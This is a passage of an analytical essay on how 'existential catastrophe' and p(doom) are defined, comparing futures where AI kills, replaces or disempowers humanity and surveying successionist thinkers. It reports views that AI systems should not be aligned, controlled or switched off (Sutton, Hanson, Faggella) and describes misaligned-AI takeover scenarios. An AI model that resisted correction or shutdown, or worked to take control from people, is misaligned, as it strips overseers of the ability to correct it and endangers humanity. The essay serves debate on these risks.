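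The same paper gives an example in which lowering the probability of existential catastrophe makes the future worse on average. Governments can form a strong world government that reduces the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0% but makes the future permanently 5% less valuable. If a future in which humanity survives without the world government is worth 100, the expected value without it is 0.99 × 100 = 99, and the expected value with it is 95. A 5% loss is below the threshold for an existential catastrophe, so a person who looked only at p(doom) would choose the world government despite its lower expected value.

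### Whether AI can count as humanity

In Bostrom's 2013 paper, "humanity" means Earth-originating intelligent life, and "intelligent" means capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. A sufficiently advanced AI would meet that description. Bostrom discusses civilisations of superintelligent machines that reach technological maturity, and says the biological concept of a species need not match what we have reason to value. He also suggests that permanently preventing humans from transforming their nature might be an existential catastrophe.

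Taken literally, Bostrom's 2013 definition of humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life means that the death of every human is not "human extinction" if capable AI systems survive. The definition is also hard to reconcile with one of the "bangs" in his 2002 paper, in which someone asks a badly programmed superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem and it turns the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom lists this as a way for Earth-originating intelligent life to go extinct, but the superintelligence is itself intelligent and comes from Earth. Under the 2013 classes, the outcome would be a flawed realisation if the machine reached technological maturity and was not conscious. Bostrom gives a similar example there, in which machines without consciousness replace biological intelligence and build a very wealthy civilisation with arguably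 nobody in it to enjoy the wealth, and calling that a catastrophe requires a value judgment.

Ord also uses "humanity" broadly. In a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, he includes any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to, and says humans matter to his definition because they can respond to moral reasons. Greaves instead requires intelligence and sentience, so an AI that reasoned well about ethics but felt nothing might belong to humanity in Ord's sense but not in hers. But Ord would not necessarily welcome such a successor. He lists replacing ourselves with machines incapable of feeling as a "desired dystopia", a bad future that people choose because they don't realise how much less valuable it is.

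The standard definitions therefore don't settle whether AI replacing humanity would be an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks it need not be, because it matters more fundamentally that large numbers of beings have good lives throughout the long future, whether these are the AIs themselves or beings the AIs create.

Bostrom also counts a situation as an existential risk if we know exactly what will happen but reasonably think it might be existentially bad. Someone who is certain that future B will happen, but gives a 30% probability to the view that even flourishing AIs have little moral value, could therefore report a 30% existential risk. Another person with the same forecast and no moral doubts could report 0% or 100%.

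### The definitions applied to futures A to E

Since "potential" is best understood as expected value, the main difference is whether people judge a future by its actual value or by its expected value at the decisive moment. The table is based on the assumption that extinction would be an enormous loss.

| Future | Catastrophe by actual value? | Catastrophe by expected value? |
|---|---|---|
| A: all humans die, and unfeeling AI remains | Yes | Yes, unless the AI seemed likely to create beings with good lives |
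| B: AI kills all humans, and conscious AI flourishes | Only if the AIs' future is worth much less | Only if people had reason to expect that it would be |
| C: AI controls nearly everything, and humans live well | Depends on the value of both shares | Depends on the expected value of both shares |
| D: humans freely hand over the world and dwindle | Only if the AIs' future is worth much less | Only if people had reason to expect that it would be |
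| E: permanent human dictatorship | Yes, if it realises little value | Yes, unless escape or good rule seemed likely |

Future A is the clearest case, but judging it by expected value and by actual value can still give different results. Suppose that when the last human dies, the evidence supports a 60% chance that the AI systems will create beings whose lives are worth as much as humanity's future would have been. The expected value then falls from 100 to 60, which is not a catastrophe even if α is 0.5. But in A no such beings ever exist, so all of the value is actually lost.

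In B, the killing itself can matter very little to someone who adds up value over the whole future. Bostrom estimates that Earth alone could support at least 10 million billion more human lives of normal length, and eight billion deaths are less than a millionth of that. If the AIs' lives are worth as much as the human lives they replace, B falls far short of an existential catastrophe for any reasonable α, although everyone alive has been killed. But the definitions don't require people to add up value in this way. Greaves allows for kinds of value other than welfare, so someone could hold that a future founded on mass killing has lost most of its worth, and could then call B an existential catastrophe but not D, where humans chose to hand over the world.

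A permanent dictatorship like the one in E is a standard example of an existential catastrophe. In Bostrom's 2002 classification, it would be a crunch if the rulers halted technological progress and a shriek if they allowed posthumanity but realised very little of its value. But a permanent dictatorship is not bad by definition. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that the society under a permanent dictator could be anything from the worst possible to the best possible, depending largely on what the dictator wanted.

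Whether C counts as an existential catastrophe depends partly on what the AI systems do with their share. The same paper describes a misaligned superintelligence that conserves humans, much as humans have conserved giant pandas, but creates a nearly worthless future. The paper calls this an existential catastrophe.

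## Survival with most of the value lost

Humans live comfortably in futures C and F, but they have only a small share of the resources in C and realise less than 1% of the attainable value in F. The argument for counting both as doom begins with the fact that a civilisation from Earth could eventually reach an enormous number of stars. If the value of a future is proportional to the resources it uses, a humanity that never leaves the Solar System misses nearly all the value it could have had, however pleasant life there is.

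This argument assumes that humanity could reach the stars, that more of them would keep adding value, that nobody else will put them to good use, and that the future should be compared with the best one available rather than with the present. Someone who rejects any of these assumptions can expect the same future without calling it doom.

### The cosmic endowment

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could eventually reach and use. One common estimate is about 4 billion galaxies. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025) uses 20 billion in *Better Futures*, a series of essays for the research group Forethought. At 100 billion stars per galaxy, even the lower estimate gives 4 × 10²⁰ stars, or 50 billion for each person alive today.

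MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, his co-author on two of the essays, think settling other star systems is feasible and likely, and could begin within decades if AI drives explosive industrial growth. Sceptics reply that travel between stars may never repay its cost, that orbiting debris could trap people on Earth, or that a contented civilisation might prefer to use its resources for other things. If the galaxies are out of reach, people lose nothing by staying in the Solar System, and a flourishing civilisation there could belong under G.

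But such doubts have to be very strong to make much difference. If a forecaster gives humanity only a 1% chance of ever settling the 4 billion galaxies, the expected number is still 40 million, so anyone who values all galaxies equally will think that permanent confinement to the Solar System forfeits nearly everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse's benchmark is even less sensitive to doubt. They compare each future with a "best feasible" one, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If humanity has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the galaxies and using them superbly, the benchmark is at least that good.

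For there to be a loss in C, the AI systems must also waste the stars they use. Sparing the Solar System may show that their values aren't wholly alien, but it is weak evidence that they would do something worthwhile with everything else. They give up only one star in 4 × 10²⁰, so a very faint concern for humans would be enough. Suppose, then, that they create nothing of value with their share.

### One galaxy out of 4 billion

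In a generous version of C, humanity permanently keeps one galaxy out of 4 billion and flourishes there. If value is proportional to resources, humanity keeps only one 4-billionth of the attainable value. That is an existential catastrophe by any threshold anyone has proposed.

The result changes if value grows with the logarithm of the number of stars, so that each tenfold increase adds the same amount. One galaxy has 10¹¹ stars. The logarithm of 10¹¹ is 11, and the logarithm of 4 × 10²⁰ is about 20.6. Humanity then keeps 11 ÷ 20.6, or about 53%, of the value and loses less than half.

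That 53% depends on treating a civilisation with one star as worth zero. In general, the share of the value that humanity keeps is

log(n ÷ z) ÷ log(N ÷ z)

where n is the number of stars humanity keeps, N is the number it could have had, and z is the number that is worth zero. Somebody has to choose z. It can't be zero stars, because the logarithm falls without limit as the number of stars approaches zero.

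| How value grows | Humanity keeps one star | Humanity keeps one galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to stars | 2.5 parts in 10²¹ | 2.5 parts in 10¹⁰ |
| With the logarithm, one star worth zero | 0% | 53% |
| With the logarithm, a billionth of a star worth zero | 30% | 68% |

The second row implies that a flourishing Solar System has no value, which few people would accept. A billionth of the Sun's output is about twice the sunlight that reaches Earth, so the last row puts the zero point much closer to the scale on which humans live now. In that row, the Solar System has 30% of the attainable value. Losing the other 70% counts as a catastrophe if the threshold is a loss of half the value, but not if it is a loss of 90%.

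The size of the universe hardly matters on the logarithmic view. MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate of 10²² stars lowers the 53% only to 50%.

### Whether value levels off

People who think value is proportional to resources usually hold the total view, on which the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. If the value of a planet full of happy people doesn't depend on what is happening elsewhere, the billionth such planet is worth as much as the first. Someone who denies this has to accept that the value of a new happy planet depends on how many others there are. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls it absurd that the lives of ancient societies or distant aliens should affect what it is best to do today.

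The view that value is proportional to resources has a consequence that hardly anyone would accept. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at any time are wonderfully happy and free, war has ended, and nature has recovered. On the proportional view, that future is worth less than a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction.

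The two of them also use such gambles to define quantities of value. They set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. A future is worth 0.5 if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction. So someone who thinks the certain utopia is better than this gamble must value that utopia at more than 0.5. They distinguish this from what people ought to choose, since someone might think that the gamble has better prospects but that it would be wrong to take such risks with other people's lives.

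The logarithm is a convenient example of value that levels off, but there isn't much evidence that value follows it. Psychologists have found that perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and *Beyond Existential Risk* considers whether pleasure works the same way. Even if it does, this describes what happens inside one mind and gives no reason to think that one person's happiness counts for less because somebody living around another star is happy.

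Value might instead have a ceiling. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that most views of this kind end up close to the view that value is proportional to resources. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of other civilisations, everything humanity could do would change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, the curve relating value to resources is almost straight, so the value humanity adds is still roughly proportional to the resources it uses.

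The ceiling could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. The result then depends on whether good and bad things are capped separately or together. Suppose they have separate, symmetric limits, and a single happy star system gets more than halfway to the limit on goodness. A single miserable star system then gets more than halfway to the limit on badness, so one among 10²² would cancel more than half the attainable value. If people instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, a universe in which a million galaxies of misery exactly offset the happiness elsewhere is worth nothing, but adding one happy star system makes it nearly as good as possible.

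A commenter under *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, suggested multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population that levels off, so that one more happy star system would barely change the total. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a similar view and that it avoids the sudden jump. But the view still has to exclude everyone outside humanity's influence, and it can imply that early extinction would be good. It limits how good a future can be but not how bad, so a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one.

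These are serious problems for views on which value levels off, but they don't show that value is proportional to resources, because that view also has a consequence almost nobody accepts. A person could reasonably stay unsure and average over several views. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's illustrations, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on each of two bounded views, so someone who finds all three equally likely gets an average of about 0.53. This assumes that the gap in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on all three views. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the more plausible ways of comparing the views give the unbounded one more weight, which would lower the average.

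### Today's world or the best attainable future

Humans now live on one planet, so keeping a whole galaxy would be an enormous gain. It is an almost total loss only compared with the best attainable future. Most people judge possible futures against their present lives, so they fear that life could get much worse but don't feel deprived of galaxies that nobody has ever owned.

One counterargument is that humanity already has something like an inheritance. No other intelligent beings are known to be competing for these galaxies, and until someone builds AI systems that can take them, humans have the opportunity to settle them. An heir who signs away an estate before receiving it has still lost something. The present is also an ambiguous baseline, since it could mean what humans have now or where events are heading. On the second reading, if events are already heading toward AI systems taking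 nearly everything, C is no worse than the baseline.

Describing a good future as a percentage of the best attainable one can make it sound bleak. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (2026), Moorhouse calls this a "missing mood". A future with a hundred-thousandth of the attainable value could still be far better than today's world, and its inhabitants' joys would be real.

A fixed threshold would avoid both baselines. One proposal takes the value of the happiest billion lives of 2024 as a unit and counts a future as terrible if it contains no more than a thousand units, the equivalent of a trillion such lives. Common-sense utopia, with a hundred billion people at a time, would pass that threshold in about ten generations. Extinction this century would fall far short of it. Choosing a thousand units is as much a value judgment as choosing any percentage, but the threshold doesn't change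 when estimates of the number of reachable galaxies change.

Person-affecting views give people a principled reason to ignore most of the galaxies that humans never settle, because they hold that one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. The people who would have lived in those galaxies never exist, so their absence is not worse for anyone. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of the United States, where the fertility rate fell below four children per woman in the late nineteenth century. If it had never done so, the country would now have more than a billion people. On the total view, the absence of hundreds of millions of people who would have enjoyed their lives is arguably an enormous loss, but on a person-affecting view it is not a loss for any of them.

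Someone with this view can still regard extinction as terrible, because it would kill eight billion people who want to live. They might also see a loss in C if people alive today could have used the other galaxies to live for millions of years. F is harder for them to criticise. Small changes in history affect who is born, so after a few centuries nearly everyone in F exists only because events went that way. These people are not worse off than they would have been in G, because in G they would never have lived.

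### A low p(doom) beside a high chance of catastrophe

Because of these disagreements, a low p(doom) can sound more reassuring than it is. The opening post of a LessWrong discussion pointed out that a p(doom) of 20% is compatible with a 90 to 98% chance of existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. For example, someone might use "doom" only for extinction and comparably terrible outcomes, and give those 20%. They might then give 70 to 78% to futures in which humans survive with a small fraction of the cosmic endowment, leaving only 2 to 10% for futures in which humanity keeps most of its potential.

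The post warned that people can defend the modest claim that extreme outcomes are unlikely while their audience hears that the future will probably go well. Ben Mann of Anthropic has put his probability of "x-risk", short for existential risk, at 0 to 10%. If he meant extinction, he didn't say how much of the remaining 90% or more is like C. If he meant it in Bostrom's sense, he was saying that humanity will very probably keep most of its potential, which is a much bolder forecast. The ambiguity can also make people sound more pessimistic than they are. Someone who counts even mild disempowerment as doom can report a very high p(doom) while giving extinction only a 50% chance.

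Some participants objected that Bostrom had chosen a misleading word. When people call a war existential for a country, they mean that the country could cease to exist, not just that it might grow more slowly. Others doubted that the middle outcomes deserve much attention, since it seemed improbable that an AI would take the universe but carefully leave humans alone. If they are right, extinction and existential catastrophe have similar probabilities, and the choice of word matters less. But people who disagree about that forecast still need a word that they understand in the same way.

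One commenter accepted Bostrom's category but didn't want to include extremely good futures merely because they could have been better, and so counted only losses above about 99.999% of potential value. But if value is proportional to resources, a future with a single flourishing galaxy would still count as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would need at least 0.001% of 4 billion galaxies, or 40,000 of them, to avoid one. The threshold excludes such a future only if value levels off as resources increase.

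Others would rather stop using p(doom), because the same figure can cover both literally everyone dying and a future in which everyone who is born has a very good life but humanity misses 99.99% of the value that total utilitarians care about. Preventing the first may also require different measures from preventing the second. A commenter suggested replacing "doom" with four outcomes, based on whether humans die out and whether the future realises a lot of value or little. A would be extinction with little value, and B would be extinction with a lot of value, at least for those who value flourishing AIs. F and G would be the two kinds of survival. This keeps the forecast of extinction separate, but people would still have to agree on what counts as a lot of value.

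### Why good-enough futures might be rare

So far, the lost value in C and F has come mainly from a shortage of resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that humans could control the whole cosmic endowment and still waste it. Future people might mistreat digital minds, or give them so much political power that human values disappear. They might fill the galaxies with blissful beings who have no friendships or knowledge, when those things matter too. Or they might pursue achievement and beauty when only pleasant experience has value. People living in such a world might not notice that anything is wrong.

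To show how such mistakes might add up, they treat the value of the future as a product of several factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five independent factors, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. They define the best feasible future as the one at the 99.9th percentile, which is worth about 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures reach half of that value, and about 38% fall below 1% of it. Any future in that 38% in which humans are free and comfortable would be an F.

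These results depend heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well may also be wise enough to get the other questions right. If all five factors always had the same value, the average product would rise from 0.03 to 0.17, and about 13% of futures would reach half the value of the best. A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* objected that if the future is so fragile, fixing one mistake leaves all the others, so most of the value at stake lies in worlds where things tend to go right together. MacAskill agreed for a hundred factors but was less sure about five.

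*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* raises the separate objection that a product of numbers between 0 and 1 can never be negative, whereas a civilisation that spread suffering wildlife across the galaxies could be worse than none. The possibility of negative value also affects F, because "less than 1% of the attainable value" includes amounts below zero. The humans in F could be comfortable while vast numbers of digital minds suffer out of sight.

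The model also leaves out people who deliberately try to make the future as good as possible. *Convergence and Compromise* considers whether they would succeed, either because most people come to agree on what is good or because those who care about it can trade with everyone else. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, below 1% of what it might be. After seeing some of these arguments, he raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and it is now 5 to 10%. He thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of avoiding a near-worthless future this century. If those figures were exactly 80% and 10%, making survival certain would add 2% of the best feasible value (20% × 10%), while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72% (80% × 90%).

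Even given this estimate, how many futures count as existential catastrophes depends on the baseline used to measure the loss. Suppose the best feasible future is worth 100 and the expected value given survival is 8. A future worth 5 falls 95% short of the best. But on a definition like Greaves's, which compares expected value before and after an event, settling permanently into that future loses only 3 of the 8, or 38%, which isn't a catastrophe even if the threshold is a loss of half. Settling into a future worth 1 loses 7 of the 8, or 88%. So the less value someone expects from the future, the fewer disappointing futures count as catastrophes on this definition, even though nearly all of them count when the baseline is the best feasible future.

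A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of *Beyond Existential Risk*, would broaden the category of existential catastrophe to include most decisions that permanently steer civilisation away from the best outcomes, because they leave it with less than 10% of the value it would otherwise have had. MacAskill would describe many of the same events as failures to flourish after humanity has survived.

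A p(doom) can leave out futures in which people survive and keep control but most of the value is lost. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, for example, defines p(doom) as the probability that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and puts it at 2.6%. He gives this estimate in a critique of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superintelligent AI would kill everyone. He multiplies the probabilities of five steps he thinks are necessary, each assuming the earlier ones have happened: people build superintelligent agents (90%), ordinary training fails to align them (30%), better methods also fail (30%), no frightening near miss leads to a shutdown (40%), and the AI is capable of taking over (80%).

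*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* criticises reaching a low number by dividing an argument into stages and multiplying. The five-factor model of value, in which five middling scores produce a nearly worthless future, calls for similar caution. In both cases, the answer depends on how the author divided up the problem and how the parts affect one another.

Bentham's Bulldog gives about an 8% chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, but he thinks that most of the value humanity stands to lose is in futures that are merely much worse than they could be. Suppose that all the outcomes covered by his 2.6% and 8% estimates were worthless, and that every other future had 10% of the attainable value, which is MacAskill's illustrative figure for a surviving future. The worthless outcomes would account for 10.6 percentage points of expected loss, and the other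 89.4% of futures would add 80.5 points because each would lose 90% of the attainable value. Almost nine tenths of the expected loss would then come from futures that neither estimate covers.

### A permanent human dictatorship

Future E can look like doom even if we ignore the cosmic endowment. A human dictatorship that AI makes permanent could take away the freedom of billions of people alive now, which is a loss both compared with today's world and on a person-affecting view. People who care little about unsettled galaxies may therefore worry much more about E than about F.

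Those who judge E by the best attainable future have to ask what the dictator would do with the galaxies. While writing *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse found that a surprising number of their readers thought a dictator would have a good chance of producing a mostly great future. On this view, a dictator with superintelligent advisers and unlimited time would work out what is valuable and come to want it. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers a related argument that satisfying one person's selfish desires would take only a tiny part of a galaxy's resources, so someone with even a weak wish to do good could devote nearly everything else to it.

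According to the paper, neither argument is convincing. A dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might refuse to hear moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. The dictator could also use the spare galaxies to build temples to a favourite god. These outcomes seem at least as likely as moral enlightenment, especially since people who seize absolute power are unlikely to be a random sample of humanity.

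But even a random choice of dictator can be much worse than sharing power, depending on how value grows with resources. Suppose one in five of the people who might gain power would use the stars perfectly and the rest would produce nothing of value. If one of them becomes dictator at random, there is a 20% chance of realising all the attainable value and an 80% chance of realising none. If they divide the stars equally instead, a fifth of the stars are certain to be used well.

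When value is proportional to resources, a dictatorship with a 20% chance of realising all the attainable value and a division that guarantees a fifth of the stars both have an expected value of 20%. If an existential catastrophe is defined by how much of the attainable value people fail to realise, its probability is 80% under the dictatorship. Under the division, it is zero if a catastrophe means losing more than 90% of the value, and 100% if it means losing more than half. When value grows with the logarithm of the number of stars, and one star is worth zero, a fifth of the stars gives about 97% of the attainable value. The dictatorship is then far worse than the division, because it still offers only a 20% chance of getting everything.

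Dividing power also allows people to trade, whereas someone who controls everything has no need to. *Convergence and Compromise* describes trade as the most likely route to a mostly great future if good futures are as rare as the paper suggests. For example, a group that wants wilderness and a group that wants large cities could exchange territory so that both get more of what they value.

A dictator could still rule kindly and use the resources of the stars well. E would then realise most of the value that comes from people's wellbeing, but nobody else would ever have a say in how they are governed. MacAskill leaves open whether a great future must come about through a just or legitimate process. Anyone who thinks it must can call even this version of E doom. Someone who cares only about how well people's lives go might want to classify it as G, but G requires humans as a whole to stay in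 control.

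## People who would accept or welcome replacement by AI

Someone can predict that AI will replace humanity without judging whether that would be bad. Accepting replacement is also different from welcoming it, just as a woman of ninety may be sure that she will die within twenty years and be at peace with that without wanting to die. People who would accept replacement think that a world without humans, or without humans in charge, need not be worse than one that keeps them. People who would welcome it think that such a world would be better, and they usually want to help bring it about.

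The journalist Sigal Samuel combines all of these when she describes successionists in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). She says they regard AI as humanity's rightful heir, think it wrong to restrain AI or align it with human values, and want to hand the world over to it even if humans go extinct. Few of the best-known figures clearly hold all these views. These figures also mean different things by replacement. AI systems replace humans as the ones in charge in future C and as the inhabitants in future B.

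### Mind children

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, excerpted on the website organism.earth, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec describes a world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He argues that genes once carried nearly everything that made an organism what it was, but humans now depend on a growing stock of knowledge held in brains, libraries and computers. He says human DNA will be "out of a job" once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, because that culture will no longer need people to keep it going.

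Twelve years later, Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, distinguished more carefully between what was certain and what was only possible. He called intelligent machines inevitable, barring cataclysms, because every step towards them benefits the people who take it. He wrote that robots will displace humans from essential roles, but only that they "could displace us from existence". That possibility alarmed him less than it alarmed others, because he saw the machines as children who offer humanity its best chance of a long-term future. He thought replacement would be good, and concluded that people should give the machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

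In his talk *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) expected humans to have a comfortable retirement first. Robot-run companies would pay taxes that fund pensions, and governments would lower the retirement age towards birth until most people lived on a pension. Only humans would ever have the vote. Moravec had few qualms about keeping superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", because engineers could build them to enjoy it, so he doesn't fit the part of Samuel's description about holding machines down. Anyone who wanted to become a superhuman robot would have to give up their legal standing as a human and leave Earth. In space, former humans and abandoned companies would redesign themselves and compete, and those that fell behind would likely be "eaten". Moravec thought this might be the routine fate of humans who left Earth too late.

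In both this retirement and future C, humans live well on a small share of what there is, but only C is permanent. By 2000, Moravec was writing that tame superintelligences could protect people "for a while", and that the future belongs to the wild ones.

In a 1995 interview for Wired, the writer Charles Platt suggested to Moravec that the machines would bring about humanity's demise. Moravec replied that he didn't consider it a demise, because the robots would continue humanity and would no more mean its extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents' generation. He was disputing the word "extinction" without changing his forecast. If extinction means that no humans are left alive, humans would still be extinct in a world with only his robots.

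He also told Platt that nobody would force the change on anyone, since people would choose to buy each new generation of robot. That makes his future closer to D than to B. But it differs from D, where humans knowingly hand over the world, because someone who buys a cleaning robot has not agreed to the end of the species.

The economist Robin Hanson takes up Moravec's phrase in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). He defines a person's genes as whatever parts of them code for their own behaviour and that of their descendants. He argues that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. In his view, people are now giving AI systems a tendency to express and value things like laughter, love, law and democracy, which those systems will tend to pass on to the AIs they build. He therefore calls AIs "literally our descendants" and considers it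 an evolutionary mistake to fight them for being strange. He compares fighting them to forbidding anyone to leave Earth for fear that the space colonists' descendants will one day outnumber those who stayed.

Hanson sees no good reason to expect AI to kill everyone any time soon, because progress comes in many small gains and people test AI agents constantly. He doesn't say that this would be fine. In 2023 he also thought AI was at least decades away from replacing humans in most jobs. He opposes demanding total alignment, which he likens to eternal enslavement. A reader could accept his whole argument about AIs as our descendants and still think it would be terrible for them to kill us.

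Hanson therefore disagrees on two points with Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom he quotes as expecting that everyone on Earth will die. He thinks that outcome is unlikely, and he rates a world run by strange descendants much higher than Yudkowsky's followers do. If Hanson published a low p(doom), readers couldn't tell how much of the gap between his estimate and Yudkowsky's came from each disagreement.

### Page, Musk and Sutton

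In 2015 Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism", an unfair preference for one's own species. According to Vox, Page thought that people should let digital minds take over, and Musk disagreed. The accusation suggests that Page saw preferring humans to machines as a prejudice, and so didn't think a world of digital minds would be worse merely because it contained no humans.

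This secondhand report of an argument leaves out most of what we would need to classify Page's view precisely. It gives no conditions that the digital minds would have to meet. He may have meant conscious minds, since people usually accuse each other of prejudice on behalf of beings that can be wronged, but that is a guess. The report also doesn't cover what he would think of minds that took over by killing people.

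Musk's position has since become harder to read. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then passes control to the main software. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the post to mean that Musk is ready to replace humans with machines. Musk called the outcome a success, so he was doing more than forecasting it, but he didn't mention anyone dying. He has also long held that superintelligence will leave humans "like pet Labradors", according to an Axios article quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Being Against Handoverism*. People in future C would live much like well-kept pets. The article adds that Musk has backed technology to boost human brains with computers so that people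 keep some advantage, which suggests that he doesn't simply welcome humans becoming like pets.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award in 2025 for work on machines that learn from experience, is more direct. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, he suggests seeing AI as a stage that the universe was bound to reach, "in which case it should be embraced" with courage and pride. He needs more support than he gives there for moving from inevitability to welcome, since a ninety-year-old's death is inevitable too. He gave another reason at the National University of Singapore, where he predicted that superintelligent agents would take several decades to create and would be an "unalloyed good" for the world, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*.

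For a 2025 essay in the Wall Street Journal, David A. Price asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity. Sutton began by replying that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA", according to the extract in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. That view removes one reason to object, but someone who holds it can still object to the killing of eight billion people. Sutton also compared AIs to children, and asked whether a parent would want a button that turns a child off for doing the wrong thing.

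Sutton's alternative to control is what he calls decentralised cooperation, in which AIs and people pursue their own goals and cooperate without a common purpose. In a 2025 speech covered by the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated*, he said that both AI and human flourishing could come from it. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has also argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and that systems held in an inferior position might eventually assert themselves as humanity's successors. An AI that killed everyone would have abandoned the cooperation Sutton wants, but he doesn't seem to make cooperation a condition for a successor to take over. When he asks why something smarter than people shouldn't also be more powerful, the only qualification he mentions is intelligence.

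### Effective accelerationism

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts online as Based Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. Its supporters want to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. That July, Verdon and a writer known as bayeslord set out the movement's reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argue from physics that matter tends to arrange itself so that it captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and disperses it. Life does this well, they say, intelligent life does it better, and markets help whole civilisations do it. They conclude that the universe favours futures with larger and smarter civilisations, and e/acc aims to follow what they call the "will of the universe".

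This argument moves from what will happen to what would be good even more quickly than Sutton's does. They express their attitude to humans separately, writing that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life. Verdon counts himself among the movement's post-humanists, who think consciousness and intelligence will have to move into non-biological forms to reach the stars.

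Such a move could mean that people upload themselves, or that they build new minds and die out. Verdon and bayeslord don't say which, so their text is better evidence that they would accept replacement than that they want humans gone. Vox describes e/acc as willing to go ahead "even at the expense of humanity". Online readers have also argued over this point. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* complained that the post spent much of its length on what Yudkowsky thinks Verdon thinks.

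Verdon and bayeslord consider something like future A. They see no need to worry about "zombie" intelligences, which think but feel nothing, because they expect conscious ones to outcompete them. This forecast lets them avoid choosing between two standards. If zombies won and spread across the galaxy, A would be a great success by the thermodynamic standard, because they would capture enormous amounts of free energy, but a total failure by the standard of spreading consciousness.

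### A worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who runs an AI market research firm, calls the AI he wants a "worthy successor", a name that implies approval. He says the "moral aim" of advanced AI should be to create a mind so powerful and wise that people would "gladly prefer" that it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. Wired quoted this in a report, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, on a symposium he held in a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. His invitation said the event was about a "posthuman transition", not about AI that serves forever as a tool.

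If a worthy successor is defined as one that you would gladly prefer, it is hard to dispute that its rule would be good. People can still disagree about whether any AI that could be built would qualify, and about who gets to judge. One guest on The Trajectory, Faggella's interview series, took a worthy successor to be a civilisation guided towards greater wisdom, with AI tools helping humans to become better philosophers. Someone with that view could endorse the phrase without wanting AI to replace humans.

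Faggella held a second, invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, which Samuel describes in Vox. To attend, she had to agree not to name anyone she quoted except the keynote speakers. The audience included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that help shape US government AI policy.

In his talk, Faggella asked the audience to think of consciousness, the capacity for experience and moral value, as a flame that may be the rarest thing in the universe, and of humanity as the torch that now carries it. He suggested that if AI could carry the flame much further, and could have blissful experiences and forms of value beyond human imagination, people should let it. He thought it silly to tie all moral hopes to "23 chromosomes" forever, and the audience applauded loudly.

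Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the same audience that AI could remain just a tool and that he wanted it to help humans flourish. Faggella called Carson brave and said the room was probably the only one in the country where most people disagreed with him.

About two dozen people went on to a hotel balcony for drinks, where their views varied. A biologist hoped that humans would merge with AI, which would then direct its own evolution and theirs, though he expected only a select group to make it through. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be all right if no humans survived, because AI systems have learned from human writing and so the human spirit would in some sense live on. "So on the cosmic level, I'm okay with it," he told Samuel.

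He is the clearest case in Samuel's article of someone who accepts extinction itself. She cannot name him, so nobody can check whether he meant it as a settled view or as talk over cocktails. She also openly opposes the successionists and wants a new humanism to defeat them. She writes that their view is not fringe and is becoming highly influential. The guest list shows that the view interests people with influence, but Carson was also on it, and we cannot tell from the applause or the host's joke how many guests would accept future B.

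Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many people in Silicon Valley reject successionism because they want to become posthuman themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres thinks the label hides how much the two camps share, since both want posthumans to replace the biological species. Still, people who expect to be uploaded think they will survive the change, while successionists expect other beings to succeed them.

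### The same forecast without the welcome

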